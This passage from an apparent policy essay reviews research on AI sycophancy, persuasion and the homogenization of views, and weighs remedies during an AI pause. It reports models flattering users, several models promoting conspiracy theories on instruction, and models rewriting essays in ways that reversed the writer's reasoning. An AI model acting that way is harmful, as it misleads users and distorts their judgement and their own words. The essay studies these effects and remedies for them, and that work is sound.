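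Many people are exposed to such risks. Surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite found that 30% of teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and that nearly half of adults under thirty in one sample had asked AI for advice about a relationship. Wiblin estimates that hundreds of millions of people consult AI about personal matters, including their political opinions and how to treat other people. These figures don't measure how many people follow the AI's advice. MacAskill expects people to hand over more of their decisions as they come to trust AI advisers, and thinks many will not mind much which way the advisers guide them.

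### Remedies during a pause

The experiments and records all concern models that companies had already released or that anyone could have built from them, so a pause that left existing models in use would leave these risks in place. It would matter mainly by affecting the remedies, most of which don't need a more capable model.

**Training against flattery.** Developers can make a model less flattering. For the conversations about real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues modified one model to flatter and another not to, and checked that the second endorsed users' actions less readily than commercial models do. But the usual training, which relies on a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested one such predictor that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred answers that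 carried more of the risks they had looked for in conversations. Developers can at least check for flattery in clear cases, such as when a model sides with someone whom a whole forum thinks is in the wrong. It is harder to tell whether a model is flattering a panel member when it calls her argument about AI property strong, because the argument may be strong.

A ban on large training runs need not stop this work, because adjusting a finished model takes far less computing than building one. A treaty that restricts AI research might stop it, unless the treaty includes an exception. A pause could make flattery worse if companies that can no longer compete on ability compete on how pleasant their models are. Nobody has evidence that this would happen, but users' preferences suggest it could.

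**Holding models to the truth.** Some developers already hold their models to the truth better than others. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them, and people's belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories as instructed. All four were among the most advanced models at the time, so the difference came from their developers' choices, not from general progress in AI. A pause would not prevent the other companies from making the choice OpenAI made. But a pause that lets companies keep adjusting existing models would also allow bad changes, such as the adjustment that made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate.

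A correction can work when prevention fails. In the first of these experiments, a model rebutted the false claims one by one in another conversation. This reduced belief by 19 points and left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. However, somebody has to know that a person has heard something false before it can be corrected.

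**Asking before answering.** An assistant could ask what a panel member thinks, and why, before it offers a view. The trial by Li and colleagues suggests that questions can improve a discussion, although the people in Ming's study disliked a model that only asked questions. Having members write down an answer first probably isn't enough. In the last two Kent studies, participants answered the dilemma before reading the AI's advice, but they still moved towards that advice unless its reasons were absurd. The assistant would have to ask for reasons, and perhaps withhold its recommendation. Developers can build this with current models, so a pause would not delay it.

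An assistant that refuses to flatter also has to push back, and someone has to decide which direction it pushes in. Wiblin told MacAskill that many people would find this creepy, and would worry about subtle changes to the answers if they reflected the values of someone they disagreed with. MacAskill favours a middle path, in which models prompt people to consider others and reflect on their own values but don't promote a particular moral view.

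**Disclosure.** Telling people that they are talking to an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them, respects their right to know but does little to protect their judgement, with or without a pause. The warning in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect, and the Kent participants followed ChatGPT as readily as they followed the philosopher. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

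A limit on speed and length might do more. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its persuasive effect fell by about four points, and a government could already set such a limit for its panel. Members would hear about a third as many claims in each conversation and have more time to consider each one. But they would also get less of the information that makes AI useful, and the AI would still be as persuasive as a world-class debater.

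**Independent auditing.** If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, someone else has to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these models could gain influence just by choosing which positions a model will argue for. An outside auditor could have a few thousand volunteers discuss AI property with the panel's model, under neutral instructions, and see whether their views drift in one direction. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) had already criticized developers for mostly testing models in isolation and rarely studying what happens to the people who use them. Usage records are harder for outsiders to study, since only the company holds them. No experiment has yet shown that audits make models less manipulative.

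Of the remedies, auditing would gain the most from a pause. Measuring how long the effects of persuasion last took up to ten months, and by then companies had released newer models. If companies stopped developing new models and also left their existing ones unchanged, people would still be using the audited model when the results came in.

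## Measurements of whether AI makes views more alike

Flattery and deference affect one person at a time, but when many people consult the same few models, they may all start making the same mistakes. Premise 4 could then fail for a society even if each member thought better than before. However, most research on this homogenization measures wording, and people who use the same words may still disagree about right and wrong.

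### Why groups need independent errors

Suppose the sixty panel members each estimate how much of the country's capital will belong to AI systems in thirty years. Averaging their estimates cancels out some of their errors, as with the superforecasters' median, but only if the errors are at least partly independent. If all sixty rely on the same wrong growth rate, averaging does not remove that error.

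A formula from statistics gives the effective number of independent opinions in a group. Let *n* be the number of people and *c* the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If everyone is equally reliable, averaging their estimates reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

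| Average correlation (*c*) | What 60 people count as | What 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

The result cannot exceed 1/*c*, so with a correlation of 0.1, a million people count as no more than ten. The formula assumes that every pair of people has the same correlation, but in a real panel, members who use the same model may err together while the others don't. A single average doesn't show whose opinions add the most. Correlations can also differ between kinds of cases, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes for groups of models.

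A shared model can cause a correlation of 0.1 between members' errors without making their views look more alike. Suppose the model adds the same error to all sixty members' estimates, and this error is about a third as large as the errors members typically make on their own. The estimates are as spread out as before, but the sixty members now count as only nine independent ones. Researchers who measure only the similarity of people's answers would miss this.

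Variety also matters when there is no correct number to estimate. If each member has a 5% chance of thinking of some important objection to AI property, and the chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the sixty will think of it, compared with 5% if they all think alike.

### How similar the models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 questions with many possible good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Each model answered each question fifty times. They used software to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of these answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o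 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers ordinarily are. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as a reference, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they noted that the comparison was not matched. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reference, comparing answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but less than the first comparison suggested.

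Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers to these questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that most submissions came from AI. A river appeared in 90% of the time metaphors they re-examined, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues tested moral belief more directly than studies of metaphors and advertisements, which reveal little about it. They took 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and wrote possible actions that each expressed one of ten values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose between the actions. The models favoured each value almost equally often, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models' value profiles. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample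 of the same questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Part of that contrast is due to chance, because each person answered about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000. Two models with the same profile could also choose differently in a particular dilemma. But the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average person's, so asking ten models seems to be more like asking the average person ten times than asking ten different people.

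An average person's advice would often be sensible, but it would leave out minority views, which matter most when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared advice from models and people on real dilemmas. Where people disagreed strongly, the models drew on a narrower set of values than people did. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that models and people stated for stories in different languages. People's answers varied much more across languages than nearly all the models' answers did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of 14 languages.

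### How much rival models differ

One reply is that people can choose between models with different views. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models from six developers 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. The models agreed on about half of the 119 possible positions. They differed most on a few subjects, including a transcendent source for morality, tradition as a source of knowledge, and collectivism, which only DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models endorsed. The panel member whose faith reserves ownership for persons might therefore get different answers from different models on the question she cares about most.

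Models may vary less in their political leanings. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers differed systematically in the moral concerns they stressed, but most gave more weight to liberal concerns and less to conservative ones than the average American does. The more capable models were further from that average. If this pattern continues, switching to a rival model or waiting for a better one may not give a conservative panel member an adviser that takes her starting point seriously.

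Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. If their errors had been independent, the models' majority answer should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on one question in eleven. Human raters also shared errors, but were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters.

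Adding more models hardly helps. In a similar test, 32 models counted as only about two (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 on rough numerical estimates, which are closer to the panel's forecast. At that correlation, thirty answers count as 1.65 independent ones.

Choosing models from different developers somewhat reduces the errors they share. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. At those correlations, however many models are used, they would count as at most about two independent models if they come from one family and about three if they come from different families.

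These figures describe the models, but the panel members who consult them also bring their own judgement. The tests also had known answers. For moral verdicts such as "AI systems should never own property", nobody can calculate how strongly errors correlate without first knowing which verdicts are wrong.

### Experiments on writing with AI

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had people write short stories, some with ideas from a model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but those stories were also more alike. This loss of variety is hard to prevent because each writer benefits from the help and has no reason to give it up.

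The same thing can happen when people write arguments. Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone with essays they wrote with one of two models. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, writing with the model trained to follow instructions made different people's essays more alike. A set of essays can lose variety even if all the writers keep their original opinions.

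Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked at the positions people took. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Those who had it write much of the text produced nearly 70% more essays that took neither side, and more often said the essay was not in their own voice. But participants decided how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

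The second part of the study avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them. When the students had revised their own essays, they made small changes in many directions. All three models made large changes in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

In one case the change reversed the writer's reasoning. A student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. In the version with "corrected" grammar, America was not ready because the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. If citizens used a model to tidy their four thousand letters, the panel might receive opinions that some senders do not hold.

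Other experiments have measured whether the writers' own opinions change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and others had one that suggested text against it. People's writing and their later survey answers both moved towards the view in the suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

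These are changes in moral and political opinion, not just wording. But as in the persuasion experiments, the researchers had slanted the AI on purpose, and an ordinary assistant may move people less. And a slant makes a society's views more alike only if most people use assistants with the same slant. If supporters and opponents of AI property each chose an assistant that agreed with them, the two sides could move further apart.

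### Changes in published text and speech

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is about style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more alike and less complex but left the main content the same.

People have also begun to talk more like AI. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed unscripted conversation in more than 800,000 podcast episodes. They estimated how often speakers would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve", a word ChatGPT uses especially often, about 44% more than this estimate.

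The researchers then had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". When the participants later described new pictures on their own, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

Use of "delve" has since fallen below the estimate, though "showcase" and "meticulous" have stayed popular. The fall began around the time people learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. A shared moral assumption would be harder to notice and avoid, because no single word marks it.

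Peer reviews give some evidence about judgement as well as style. An earlier analysis found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on how clear and important the research was. The reviewers who relied on AI may have been more lenient or hurried to begin with. But AI may also have changed the standards that reviewers applied, which is closer to what the panel should worry about.

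### When people and models learn from each other

AI influences people, and companies train AI models on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench false beliefs and presents a mathematical model of it.

In the model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person keeps making measurements that are imprecise but right on average. They share their beliefs only with an AI, which combines them and reports the result back. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes too confident. In the next round, the AI learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everybody else.

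Let *k* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The outcome depends on *k* × *a* × *b*:

- If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.
- If it is more than 1, false confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the whole group settles on a wrong answer.

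If *a* and *b* are equal, lock-in among the sixty panel members occurs once both exceed about 0.13, which is a low threshold. But *a* may shrink as the number of users grows. If a developer gave all users together only as much weight as one person, *a* would be 1/*k*, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

People give AI some weight even on simple questions. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. When an AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time.

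Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which played people with opinions on four topics, including population decline. Another copy combined their opinions and passed them back as an expert's view. On every topic, the group ended up close to one extreme. However, a small model playing a person may adopt the expert's view more readily than a real person would, and no new evidence entered the discussion.

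The researchers analyzed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages. Over time, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of three switches to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the heaviest users, six measures all pointed to a loss of variety after such switches, but only two were statistically significant.

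Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, since other changes at the same time could explain the drops. The concepts people mention are also an indirect measure of what they believe, because two users can both ask about AI property and want opposite laws.

In one respect, the problem could be worse for moral questions than the mathematical model suggests. People in the model can always return to their measurements, which pull them towards the truth if they don't trust the AI too much. Someone who asks whether AI systems deserve property has only intuitions and arguments that the AI may already have influenced.

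A pause could weaken the loop. If companies stopped training models on users' conversations, *a* would fall to zero, and in Qiu and colleagues' model the group would reach the truth. The real loop might continue more weakly, because models that search the web would still find text people had written with AI. The same few models would also stay in use for longer, so any errors they share would have more time to spread.

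### Older influences and good convergence

Schools, churches and mass media also make people's views more alike, and nobody has measured whether AI does so more strongly. AI's effect could be weaker. Someone in a village with one church and one newspaper may hear more varied opinions from a chatbot than from the neighbours. But churches and newspapers often disagree publicly with their rivals. Yakura and colleagues point out that a chatbot merges many voices into one and delivers it in private conversations, and that only a few companies make chatbots. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a forum post, adds that people who rely on the same model may take on its moral commitments without choosing them.

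Convergence can also be a good sign. If AI corrected every panel member who thought that only humans can legally own property, the panel's views would become more alike and more accurate. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people come to agree on both sides of the threshold, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether they have found the truth.

Three tests would help tell good convergence from bad. On factual questions, researchers can check whether accuracy rises along with agreement. They can also reverse the model's slant and see whether people follow it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people moved towards whichever side their assistant took, so better arguments for one side can't explain the movement. Researchers can also check whether people who start from different views and use different sources reach the same conclusions.

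A government could combine these tests before it convened the panel. It could randomly assign 2,000 volunteers to use one of three rival models or no AI, have them discuss whether AI systems should own property, and ask for their views and reasons before the discussion, just after it and six months later. If every group came to favour letting AI systems own property only through a human trustee, and members could still defend the idea after six months, that would be some evidence that the arguments for it are good. If each group that used a model moved towards that model's usual answer, the models were probably steering people.

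The results would be hardest to interpret if the three AI groups agreed with each other but not with the group without AI. The models' answers might have included a point that the group without AI missed, or they might all have contained the same error. The researchers could then show the group without AI the AI groups' best arguments, along with the best replies, and see whether people in that group changed their minds.

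Even this experiment couldn't prove a moral conclusion true, because people of one period can share a mistake without AI. And if people partly make their own values, two groups might reflect well and still settle on different laws. Convergence would then be neither good nor bad in itself, and it would matter more whether people could still change their minds.

### Ways to restore variety

Users can ask a model for minority views. When Huang, Qin and colleagues told models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. So models can identify actions that fit values they rarely favour. Prompting a model to consider a wider range of values, the technique in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, greatly reduced the gap between the model's values and people's. But a panel member has to know that a view is missing before she can ask for it,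 so the panel's staff would do better to build such prompts into the tool.

More varied answers don't always contain more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to avoid what most models would write. All five increased the measured variety. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A panel that asked for twenty objections to AI property might therefore get only four distinct objections, reworded to make twenty.

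Developers can also train models to present the range of views that people consider reasonable, which is the aim of *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such work, warns that testers must check that people support or would defend the views, and must not count paraphrases as separate views. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable, and a model that listed only respectable opinions on AI property could leave out the one that later generations think correct.

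The stage at which people use AI also matters. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people from different language backgrounds wrote metaphors with AI help at different stages. Most of the lost variety came from using AI to produce the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, the group still benefited from its members' different backgrounds. The panel could therefore have members write down their own objections before they open the tool. If AI then edited the text, they would need to compare the edited version with the original, given what happened to the essays on self-driving cars.

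To break the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, a model must recognise when it receives the same evidence twice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to use information about where each report came from. In a test with yes-or-no questions, the models' confidence drifted about 90% less over eight rounds of repeating a report than it did with ordinary training.

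If a thousand of the four thousand letters repeated one campaign group's argument, the model could treat them as a single piece of evidence about whether the argument is sound. They would still count as support from a thousand people. However, the method works only if someone records where the arguments came from, and citizens who got theirs from the same chatbot may not mention it.
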